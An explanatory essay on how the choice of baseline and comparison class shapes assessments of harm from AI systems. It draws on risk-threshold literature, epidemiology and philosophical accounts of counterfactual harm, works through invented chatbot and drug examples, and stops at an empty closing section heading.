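# Baselines and comparison classes for measuring harm from AI systems

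## What a baseline is and why it can change the verdict

Measuring the harm an AI system does means comparing its outcomes with some other state of affairs, called a baseline. The baseline can be a world without the system, a human professional doing the same job, a rival product, or last year's version of the system. A chatbot user who falls into a crisis might have done so without the chatbot, and a program that misses tumours might still miss fewer than the radiologists it replaced. Two assessors who agree on every fact about a system can still disagree about whether it is harmful if they choose different baselines.

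To estimate a baseline, an assessor needs data about a group of people, systems or cases, called the comparison class. An assessor can estimate the same baseline from different comparison classes. For example, to estimate what would have happened to a chatbot's users without it, the assessor could use data on non-users in general, non-users of the same age, or the users themselves before they signed up. These estimates will not necessarily be the same.

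Risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it, combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses, with no baseline subtracted. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk under the chosen baseline

Subtracting the baseline matters little when an AI system creates a new danger, such as evading human control, because the baseline is then close to zero. Where AI adds to an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues think that a limit on risk should usually refer to marginal risk. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than absolute risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context. There is therefore little evidence for estimating their absolute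 probability, but a comparison can still be informative.

Either measure needs a rate, not just a count of incidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that raw counts combine how readily people report incidents, how many people are exposed to the system, and how often exposure leads to harm. They studied conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports. Because some entries cover a great many people, the estimated count of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. When they estimated harm and exposure separately, they found that total harm had risen but harm per use had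 fallen. The choice of exposure unit can also change the result, because if users start talking to a chatbot twice as often, harm per conversation can fall while harm per user rises.

### Cause, comparison and acceptability

In arguments about harmful AI, people often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether the system caused harm, whether it is worse than the alternatives, and whether its risk is acceptable.

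Whether an AI system caused a harm depends on what would have happened to the same people otherwise. Counterfactual harm means being worse off than one would have been under a stated alternative. Lawyers use the "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the model. Koessler and colleagues treat that test as a minimum. On its own it would count too many harms, since a general-purpose system contributes a little to an enormous number of outcomes. One way they suggest to narrow it is to count only direct effects, which would include harm to users and harm by criminals who use the system, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

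Sometimes people can find out only whether a system is worse than the alternatives. An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with AI may have no reliable record of how often either one is wrong, because the true outcomes arrive late, cost too much to establish or never become known. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs no true answers to compare the AI system with the process it would replace. They observe that such records are often missing for long-standing processes that people consider safe by convention. The comparison can show only that the new process is no riskier than the old one, and the old one may never have been safe.

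Judging whether a risk is acceptable requires a standard, and some standards are absolute limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Regulators can still use comparisons to set such limits. Koessler and colleagues describe regulators who looked at the risks people already accept when they drive, and US nuclear regulators who looked at coal, the competing way to generate electricity. In European transport regulation, the GAMAB principle (French for "globally at least as good") makes the comparison itself the standard. It requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so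 the level of safety it guarantees depends on how safe existing systems are.

The safest system available can still cause harm, and it can still be too dangerous to use. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, argues that the concept of marginal risk excuses unacceptable risk-taking. Its example supposes three developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. With one developer removed, it is still 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. Each developer can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of about three percentage points while running an absolute risk of 80 per cent. Marginal risk cannot be used to judge whether a risk is acceptable, though it remains the right measure for a customer choosing between two products.

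### An invented chatbot

In this invented example, 12 in every 100,000 users of a chatbot suffer a serious harm each year. The rate is 8 among people who do not use it, 10 for a rival, 12 on average for systems of equal capability, and 5 for a careful human service that does the same job. The rate for the chatbot's previous version was 15.

| Baseline | Baseline rate per 100,000 a year | Difference | Ratio | Verdict on the chatbot |
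|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 8 | +4 | 1.5 | Its users fare worse than other people |
| Previous version | 15 | −3 | 0.8 | It is getting safer |
| A rival | 10 | +2 | 1.2 | It is the more dangerous product |
| Systems of equal capability | 12 | 0 | 1.0 | It is ordinary for its kind |
| Careful human service | 5 | +7 | 2.4 | It is far below a good professional standard |

Every row is accurate. With a million users, the chatbot's absolute risk comes to 120 serious harms a year. Depending on the row, that is an excess of 40, 30 fewer than before, or exactly the expected number. No row establishes that 120 is tolerable or that the chatbot caused any of these harms.

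The gap between users and non-users is the one most likely to reflect who uses the service. People in distress may seek out a chatbot. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without the chatbot people in distress suffer serious harms at a rate of 28 per 100,000, and everyone else at a rate of 3. If 20 per cent of non-users are in distress, their overall rate is 8. If 36 per cent of users are in distress, their rate would be 12 even if the chatbot had no effect. If half of users were in distress, their expected rate would be 15.5, so an observed rate of 12 would mean the chatbot was preventing harm.

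The same doubt applies to the comparison with the human service. A careful service might send its gravest cases to a hospital, and if only 8 per cent of the clients it kept were in distress, it would show a rate of 5 without any special skill. The rival may attract a different age group. People might use some systems of equal capability mostly for writing code. The comparison with the previous version is probably the least open to this doubt of the five, provided that most users moved to the new one, but its two rates still come from different years.

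Epidemiologists have a rule of thumb that a ratio far from 1 is less likely to result from confounding, meaning some other difference between the groups that produces the gap. The rule appears in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting studies without random assignment. A ratio of 1.5 is not far from 1, so the rule gives little reason to dismiss confounding.

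### Ratios and differences

The table gives each comparison as both a ratio and a difference because the two can mislead in opposite ways. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks, and yet the ratio is 1.05 in both cases. WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) puts deaths from ischaemic heart disease, a somewhat wider category than heart attacks, at 9.5 million in 2023, so a 5 per cent increase would be 475,000 more deaths. The Florida Museum of Natural History's *The ISAF 2025 shark attack report* counts 12 shark-related deaths worldwide in 2025, so a 5 per cent increase would be less than one more death.

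A ratio exaggerates an effect when the outcome is rare. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes*, written for researchers in global health, gives the hypothetical example of a subsidy that raises the uptake of malaria tests from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. Uptake doubles, but only one more person in 10,000 takes a test. When the outcome is common, a ratio can make a large effect sound trivial. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a 2025 supplement to the CONSORT standard for clinical trials, cites a comparison of two stomach-acid drugs in hospital patients. The ratio of deaths was 1.05, and the difference was 0.93 percentage points, or about nine deaths per thousand patients, though the margin of error just included zero.

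Ratios tend to vary less than differences from one population to another. The classic risk factors for heart disease had similar relative effects on men in Northern Ireland, France, the United States and Germany, although the underlying risk varied a great deal between those countries. Suppose the invented chatbot does multiply harm by 1.5, and a clinic offers it to patients whose background rate is 80 per 100,000 instead of 8. The extra harm will be 40 per 100,000, but an assessor who had kept only the difference from the general population would have predicted 4. Ratios are not always steadier, however. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* also cites a study of high blood pressure in which a constant difference fitted the data better than a constant ratio.

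A company that can choose between reporting a ratio and reporting a difference can make its product look safer without stating anything false. Center for Health Journalism's *Reporting the findings* (2017) describes "mismatched framing" in medical journals, where a study gives a treatment's benefits as ratios and its side effects as differences, so that the benefits look big and the harms look small. The maker of the hypothetical chatbot could likewise announce that serious harms have fallen by a fifth since the last version and that users face only four more per 100,000 than non-users. The clinical guidelines call for reporting both measures. Koessler and colleagues, who are concerned with setting limits on risk, want the increase stated in absolute terms.

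### The reference class problem

Choosing a comparison class raises an old problem in probability theory, which is that a person belongs to many classes with different rates of harm. Suppose one user of the invented chatbot is a nineteen-year-old student in distress who talks to it every night. The chance of suffering a serious harm this year is 12 in 100,000 for a chatbot user and 28 in 100,000 for a person in distress. The student also belongs to the classes of nineteen-year-olds, students, people who use chatbots nightly, and every combination of these, each with its own rate. We can't tell from the records which rate applies to the student.

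This is the reference class problem. Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) describes it as arising when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability changes with the classification. Using the narrowest class available doesn't solve the problem, because narrower classes have fewer members, and the narrowest contains only the student, whose rate will be either zero or one.

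Philosophers had mostly regarded the reference class problem as a defect of frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens across a series of similar cases. Hájek argues that competing views face versions of it too, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. In medicine, for example, the philosopher Jonathan Fuller had proposed that doctors should understand the probability of an outcome for a single patient as a degree of belief, partly to avoid such difficulties. Devanesan (2023), in *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case*, replies that the doctor still has to decide which objective facts should constrain the belief, and that this is the same problem again.

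Hájek's own solution is partial. On his view, a harm has no probability as such, only a probability given membership of some class. We then no longer need to search for the student's one true probability, but a parent or a doctor still has to choose which of the many conditional probabilities to act on, as Hájek concedes. Measurements of harm have the same problem. The statement "four extra harms" has to be completed, for example as "four extra harms per 100,000 compared with non-users", but completing it does not show that non-users were the right people to compare with.

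### Baselines in use

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that most mature safety-critical industries judge a system against fixed criteria and a stable baseline, whereas AI developers each pick their own. Williams and colleagues list four kinds of baseline: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Other possible baselines are the process that an AI system replaces, people who do not use the system, and systems of about equal capability. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should measure human performance more rigorously and report it more openly. Several of these baselines can be either pre-AI or post-AI. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, often by assuming the technology of 2023,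 and a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, found that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which of the two they use. Koessler and colleagues point out that a post-AI baseline may or may not include the developer's own earlier systems.

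## Harm as a comparison with what would otherwise have happened

Most discussions of harm start from the counterfactual comparative account. Under this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, call this the most widely accepted definition and cite a 1986 essay by the philosopher Joel Feinberg among its sources. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a more exact version: an event is harmful overall for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where the event does not occur than she is as a result of the event. The closest possible world is the one without the event that otherwise differs as little as possible from the real world.

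Philosophers have disputed most of the account's premises, including the claim that harm is comparative, so that no condition counts as a harm by itself. Elizabeth Harman disagrees, holding that anyone who causes another person pain, disease, disability or death harms that person, whatever the alternative was. Richens and colleagues reply with the example of a thief who steals half of a lottery winner's prize. The thief has harmed the winner, even though having half the prize is not a bad condition to be in.

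Another premise is that harm is measured against what would otherwise have happened, not against how things were before. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, recounts a case from Alastair Norcross in which a dying patient is in growing pain. A doctor gives her the best treatment there is, and she still suffers more than before, but less than she would have without it. A before-and-after comparison would count the doctor as harming her. Matthew Hanser's "The Metaphysics of Harm" (2008) offers another alternative to the account, in which a person suffers harm when she loses some amount of a basic good or when something prevents her from gaining it. Richens and colleagues object that this definition cannot attribute a harm to its cause. A patient who dies has lost the same good whether the disease or the drug killed her.

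The account also adds up all of an action's effects, so invasive surgery that saves a patient's life counts as beneficial overall, even though it is harmful in one respect, which philosophers call pro tanto harm. The account also assumes there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise, and that fact depends on which default action one has in mind.

Ben Bradley's "Doing Away with Harm" (2012) lists the account's virtues but rejects it, along with the concept of harm itself, which Bradley calls "a Frankensteinian jumble". Justin Klocksiem's "A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm" (2012) answers five objections. Critics say the account implies that one can't harm people in the course of benefiting them, that it counts many harms where there is only one, and that it blurs the distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them. The fourth objection is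 that it has trouble with Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which concerns actions without which the supposed victim would never have existed. The fifth concerns pre-emption, in which a second cause would have done the same damage if the first had not.

### The formal definition

Richens and colleagues turned the account into a formula so that a program could consider harm when choosing between actions. Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom survive anyway. A risky drug cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either drug, 80 per cent of patients live. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer the mild one because it never kills a patient who would have survived without it.

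For a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm done by an action is

h(a, x, y; M) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over all the values of y*, and

- a is the action that the agent took, and ā is the default action with which it is compared;
- x is the context, meaning facts that the action cannot change, such as the patient's medical history;
- y is the outcome that occurred, and y* is an outcome that might have occurred under the default action;
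- U is utility, a number for how well off the person is;
- Y_ā is the outcome that the default action would have produced for the same person;
- M is a causal model, a set of equations and probabilities that fixes what would happen to each kind of person under each action;
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y; M) is the probability, given what actually happened, that the default action would have led to y*.

The "max" sets the harm to zero when the person would have been no better off under the default, so one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Reversing the subtraction gives the formula for benefit, b. Averaging h over the action's possible outcomes gives the expected harm, E[h], which estimates harm before acting.

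For the two drugs, let survival have a utility of 1 and death 0, and let the default be no treatment. Patients in the model have three independent traits. Half are robust and would survive untreated, 40 per cent are resistant to the mild drug, and 20 per cent are allergic to the risky one. The mild drug fails only patients who are resistant and not robust, so 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent die. The risky drug kills the allergic patients and everyone else survives, so 20 per cent die with it too. In the counterfactual sense, the risky drug harms only patients who are both robust and allergic, who are 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent of the total. The mild drug harms no one in this sense, because robust patients survive whether or not they take it.

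| Per 1,000 patients | Survive with or without the drug | Live only because of the drug | Die only because of the drug | Die with or without the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild drug | 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Risky drug | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |

The expected harm is therefore 0 for the mild drug and 0.1 for the risky one. The formula can also be applied once the outcome is known. If a patient has died on the risky drug, there is an even chance that she was robust, so the harm in her case is 0.5.

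Two actions with the same expected utility can differ in harm because expected utility depends only on the gap between benefit and harm. Richens and colleagues prove that

E[U | a, x] − E[U | ā, x] = E[b | a, x] − E[h | a, x]

The right-hand side is 0.3 − 0 for the mild drug and 0.4 − 0.1 for the risky drug. Both equal 0.3, the rise in survival from 50 to 80 per cent. Adding the same amount to benefit and to harm never changes the difference between them, so an agent that maximises expected utility will kill one patient to save another. To avoid this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty, λh, from the utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With any λ above zero, the agent prefers the mild drug.

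Aversion to harm is different from aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and can expect to get back $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to twenty, add a guaranteed $10 through a trade, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by twenty. One that penalises variance either rescales the investment or cancels it, but never makes the trade, because the trade would leave Alice's original risk unchanged. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once the penalty's weight λ is above about 12, because the trade leaves Alice $10 better off whatever the market does.

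### What a randomised trial can reveal

No trial could have produced the table of deaths above. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the treated and untreated groups are alike on average and researchers can compare their survival rates. Here they would find that 50 per cent survive untreated and 80 per cent with treatment. But each patient is in only one group, so if she dies on the drug, nobody can observe whether she would have lived without it.

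The survival rates do put limits on the number of victims. The patients whom a drug harms are those who would survive without it and die with it. There cannot be more of them than the 20 per cent who die with it. There may also be none, since everyone who dies on the drug could be among the 50 per cent who would have died anyway. If s₀ is the survival rate without the drug and s₁ the rate with it, then

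max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ share of patients harmed ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁)

which here means between 0 and 20 per cent. The mild drug and the risky drug would produce exactly the same trial results, so even an infinitely large trial of each against no treatment could not show which of them kills people who would have lived. The lower limit is above zero only if the drug makes survival worse on average. In the same way, a trial that gave a chatbot to half of its participants could show whether their average distress rose or fell, but it could not count the participants who became worse off because of the chatbot.

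To get a single number, an analyst has to assume something about how each patient's two possible outcomes are related. If they are assumed to be independent, the share harmed is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent for both drugs, which is right for the risky drug and wrong for the mild one. The analyst could instead assume that patients who do well without treatment also tend to do well with it, which is plausible in medicine and lowers the upper limit on the share harmed. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, stress that no experiment can test such assumptions, because no one can observe both outcomes for the same person. Data on patients' characteristics can narrow the limits, especially when the outcome is simply survival or death, but may not yield a single figure.

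Richens and colleagues rely on an assumption of this kind when they apply their method to real drug doses. Using a model fitted to data from randomised trials, they find doses that are much less harmful than the ones a standard method selects, with no loss of efficacy. The accuracy of their harm estimates depends on the model's assumption that a patient who does better than average on one dose would do better than average on any other, by the same number of standard deviations.

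Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, treat an AI system as choosing its actions with an internal model of the world. They prove that observers cannot work out from the system's behaviour alone how much harm that model predicts the system's decisions will do, because different internal models can fit the same behaviour.

### Three tuberculosis treatments

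Sawant and Stensrud's main objection is that counting the people harmed can rank treatments in a circle. Their hypothetical example concerns patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six possible outcomes from worst to best, with each outcome's rank shown in brackets.

| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
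| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop tuberculosis that resists even strong antibiotics (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) |

Suppose that doctors currently give no treatment, and a trial compares this with strong antibiotics. The antibiotics harm patients who would otherwise have kept a latent infection but instead develop the highly resistant form. Half of the treated patients develop that form. If this half includes the whole sixth of patients who would have died untreated, the share harmed is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. If it includes none of them, the share harmed is 1/2. All the other patients are better off, so between 1/2 and 2/3 benefit. Benefits are at least as common as harms, so the doctors switch to strong antibiotics.

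A second trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones, which are now the standard treatment. As in the first trial, between 1/3 and 1/2 of patients would do worse after the change and the rest would do better, so the doctors switch to weak antibiotics. Each switch helped at least as many patients as it harmed, but together they leave between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients worse off than under the original policy of no treatment.

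The example adapts non-transitive dice. One die has the numbers 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, a second has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, and a third has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6. The second die beats the first more often than not, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. This circle is possible because every win counts the same, whatever its size. Likewise, when Sawant and Stensrud count patients, one who escapes death counts the same as one who escapes a year of nausea.

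This objection applies less to the formula of Richens and colleagues, because it weights each loss by its size. If utility is the place in the ranking, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5, and the benefits and harms of any switch are equal. With λ at zero, the doctors would be indifferent between the three. With any λ above zero, they would keep giving whichever treatment they started with, since every switch does some harm relative to it. The ranking of treatments is no longer circular as long as the baseline stays fixed, but it still depends on the baseline.

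Sawant and Stensrud prefer a population-level definition, which they call interventionist harm. A new treatment is harmful in this sense if patients who receive it have lower average utility than patients who receive the standard treatment. Each treatment has a single average, so A cannot be more harmful than B if B is more harmful than C and C is more harmful than A. The ranking is also the same whichever treatment doctors start from. A randomised trial can measure interventionist harm because the definition requires only the average utility in each group.

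This definition requires a number for how good each outcome is, and the result can depend entirely on those numbers. Sawant and Stensrud first give the six outcomes utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. Strong antibiotics then score 6, weak antibiotics 5 and no treatment about 4.2. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses, and no treatment scores about 6.7, weak antibiotics about 5.8 and strong antibiotics 5. Both scales rank the six outcomes in the same order, and Sawant and Stensrud say that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments.

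Population averages also leave out the individual victims. The mild and risky drugs have the same average, so the two are equally harmful on the interventionist definition, although in every 1,000 patients the risky drug kills 100 who would have lived. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses the familiar case of a hospital that could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by and transplanting his organs. Killing him appears to maximise expected utility. If the default is that everyone continues in their present state of health, taking the organs harms one person and leaving him alone harms nobody. The paper also compares two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total harm is the same, but most of us would object more if the victims all came from one poor minority than if they were effectively random.

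A similar dispute has divided statisticians who work on personalised medicine. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients if the treatment helps on average. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want to give extra weight to the probability of harming an individual. If the outcome is survival or death and a harm counts as much as a benefit, the two approaches recommend the same treatments. If a harm counts for more, their recommendations can differ, and the decision may depend on a quantity that a trial can only narrow to a range. In the first tuberculosis trial, if a harm counts one and a half times as much as a benefit, the results do not show whether strong antibiotics are worth giving.

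### Pre-emption and overdetermination

Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him instantly. If only one of them had fired, the man would still have died, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that neither gunman harmed him. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In pre-emption, one cause produces an outcome before another cause would have produced it. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him, and the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him. Many philosophers regard pre-emption as the most important challenge to the account, according to *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025).

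Klocksiem and Hanna accept that the heart attack was not harmful overall, unless it was more painful than the cannonball would have been. Batman was about to die, and even Bradley grants that he would have little reason to care whether the heart attack or the cannonball killed him. They argue that we are noticing that the heart attack was harmful in one respect. This reply works less well for the gunmen. On the usual definition, an event is harmful in one respect if it is bad in itself, brings about something bad or prevents something good. The man's death was instant and painless, and neither bullet prevented him from living longer, because the other would have killed him anyway. Hanna therefore adds a clause: an event is also harmful in one respect if it belongs to a group of events that together do one of these things.

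The idea that people can harm someone together goes back to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit argued that an act which makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. To decide who belongs to the set, he looked for the smallest group of people such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would have escaped. That group includes both gunmen and leaves out the bystanders. I find no conflict here with the counterfactual comparison itself, 

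which Parfit applies to the group instead of to each of its members. But the answer has a consequence for measurement. The harm that each gunman does alone is zero and the harm that they do together is a death, so adding up the harms of individual agents can miss most of the damage. The three hypothetical developers who each reported a marginal risk of about three percentage points were in a similar position.

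Richens and colleagues deal with pre-emption by holding the second cause fixed. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob's total harm from Alice's theft is zero, because he would have lost the clubs anyway. To find what they call the direct harm, they ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs and Eve, as in reality, had not stolen them either. Bob would still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

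Someone still has to choose between the two measures. In one case from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals one dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In another, Alice shoots Bob dead because Eve is about to torture him to death and there is no other way to spare him. The equations for the two cases are identical, with positive direct harm and zero total harm. But most people would say that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him, and many would say that she did not harm him by shooting him. Richens and colleagues conclude that the question "did Alice harm Bob?" is ambiguous. That is reasonable, but it means that the formula cannot settle the cases that made pre-emption a problem, because someone must first make a moral judgement about which measure to use.

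Beckers and colleagues account for pre-emption in their definition of causing harm. Under their definition, an action can cause an outcome if a different action would have changed the outcome while some other facts stayed as they actually were. They also consider every available alternative instead of a single default action, and count an outcome as harmful only if its utility falls below a default level. For the two drugs, they set that level at the utility of being cured. The risky drug then harms all of the 20 per cent of patients who die on it, because it kills them before the disease can. The mild drug harms 16 per cent, because 20 per cent of patients die on it and four-fifths of those would have lived on the risky drug. Richens and colleagues had put the harm at 10 per cent for the risky drug and zero for the mild one.

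Each side describes a case that is a problem for the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so minimising harm would favour doing nothing over giving the risky drug. Richens and colleagues respond with the example of a drowning soldier whose officer does not try to rescue him. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but if the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed him, so the officer could not have saved him. Beckers and colleagues' definition still implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it allows us to suppose that the officer attempts the rescue and the other sharpshooter does not fire.

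### Norcross on context

Sometimes the person who does the harm is also the second cause. Norcross imagines that Bobby Knight, a basketball coach known for his temper, chokes a philosopher who has annoyed him. Knight has been taking anger-management classes, and without them he would have done something much worse. In the closest possible world where Knight does not choke the philosopher, he dismembers him, so the account implies that the choking was a benefit. Eggleston, who otherwise defends a version of the account, finds this example convincing. More generally, the more malevolent people are, the more often the account will count their cruel acts as benefits.

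Parfit's reply does not help here, because Knight has no accomplice. Neil Feit, who has developed a detailed theory of plural harm, has to accept that the choking was beneficial overall. Hanna proposes to change the comparison for free acts, and asks how the victim would have fared if Knight had not freely done anything of that type. The type depends on Knight's more fundamental intentions, in this case to hurt the victim. Hanna admits that this relies on the disputed assumption that people who act freely could have acted otherwise.

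Norcross concludes, more radically, that no single rule picks out the right comparison. He thinks that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and that which alternative is appropriate depends partly on the conversation in which people discuss the act. Suppose that Norcross's father writes a will leaving him half of the estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves none. People discussing his plans for the whole estate can truly say that the will harmed him, while people discussing his conduct as a son can truly say that it benefited him.

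Eggleston objects that this permits very odd statements, such as a person saying that she truthfully called an act harmful yesterday but that the act was not harmful. He also thinks that people who talk about harm mean to describe the act and its effects, not their own conversation. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that words such as "here" and "polite" work in the same way. Someone can truthfully say of the same event "it happened here" in one town and "it didn't happen here" in another. He adds that real disagreements would be rare, because in almost any conversation the appropriate alternative to poking someone in the eye is not poking them in the eye.

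This is reassuring for simple cases such as a poke in the eye, but less so when people have reasons to prefer different comparisons. In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, Sinnott-Armstrong argues that the context and the appropriate alternative are hard to specify adequately. He recommends stating the contrast openly, without claiming that any alternative is the appropriate one. For example, "the will harmed him" would become "the will left him worse off than having no will would have".

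Norcross gives harm almost no role in fundamental moral thinking. He describes an agent facing a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99, that control a victim's pain. Button 0 causes none, button 99 causes agony, and pressing nothing causes slightly more agony than button 99. The agent presses 99. Eggleston maintains that she benefits the victim, who would have suffered more if she had done nothing, though he adds that this does not excuse her. Norcross thinks that in any normal conversation we would compare button 99 with button 0, and would therefore count the act as a harm. But he argues that once we know what every button does, we know how bad the choice was, and deciding whether to call it a harm adds nothing. Courts cannot skip that decision because, as Eggleston points out, tort law needs a definite answer to whether a particular act harmed a particular person.

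## Choosing the default: inaction, the earlier state or normal practice

Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman harmed him. Most people would say that Batman only failed to benefit him. We need a default to distinguish harming from failing to benefit. The default states what Batman would ordinarily do or what Robin can ordinarily expect. If the default is that Batman keeps his own clubs, he does not harm Robin by keeping them.

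*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes this case from the philosophical literature and changes the background. Batman is now a professional golfer, Robin has been his reliable caddy for many years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every past season. The default is then plausibly that Robin gets clubs, so Batman harms him by keeping them. In a version by Richens and colleagues, a shop clerk fails to hand over clubs that the customer has already paid for.

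There are at least four candidates for the default: the agent does nothing, things stay as they were, the agent follows accepted practice, or the other person gets what he is owed. Under either of the first two, the friend, the golfer and the clerk do no harm. If the default is accepted practice, the golfer and the clerk do harm. If it is what the other person is owed, the clerk does harm, but the golfer does so only if years of gifts have given Robin a right to another one.

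### The earlier state

Comparing people with how they were before requires no guesses about what might have happened. *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals* (Perry, 2003) defends this baseline, which also handles overdetermination well. In a Wisconsin case from 1927, two fires joined and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The owner would still have lost the house if there had been only one fire, but each fire helped to leave him worse off than before.

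The earlier state is a less convincing baseline when someone loses an opportunity. Feinberg imagines that a kidnapper detains a contestant who would otherwise have won a million dollars at the Miss America pageant. She is no worse off than she was before, but Feinberg thinks the kidnapper harmed her. Perry thinks harm is a worsening over time, but that courts should often set damages by what would have happened without the wrong. He adds that a person who has not become worse off may still be due compensation if someone had a duty to improve her position and did not. On this view, a company could owe damages for losses that its harm figures leave out.

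If we compare only before and after, we also blame the doctor in Norcross's dying-patient case for a decline that the disease caused. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, avoids this by requiring that the event itself cause the person to be worse off than before. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, objects to accounts of this kind with a case in which a passer-by pushes a pedestrian out of the way of a car. The push saves the pedestrian's life but skins his knee, so it makes him worse off than he was a moment earlier. Zhou's account concerns harm in one respect, and the skinned knee may well count as one. But to judge the push overall, we have to consider the collision it prevented, which requires a counterfactual comparison.

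### Doing nothing

Immerman proposes comparing how a person fares with how she would have fared if the agent had left her alone. This differs from asking what the agent would otherwise have done. Suppose Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher whom he would otherwise have dismembered. The philosopher would have been unhurt if Knight had left him alone, so the choking counts as a harm.

Under this default, neglect is not a harm. Immerman accepts this, saying that an owner who neglects a dog does something very wrong without harming it. His reason is that harming seems worse than failing to help when other things are equal. For example, drowning a niece would be worse than ignoring her while she drowns, though both are terrible. It is harder to accept that neglect is not a harm when a system's only job is to act. A hospital alarm that stays silent while a patient stops breathing has done nothing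 to the patient, so an assessor using this default would record no harm.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Someone who merely breathes in a shared room slightly reduces the oxygen for everyone else. Immerman considers reading the phrase as "doing virtually nothing" or as "neither harming nor benefiting", but doesn't choose between them. The second reading can't be used to measure harm, because an assessor would already need to know what counts as harm to apply it.

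### Accepted practice and what people are owed

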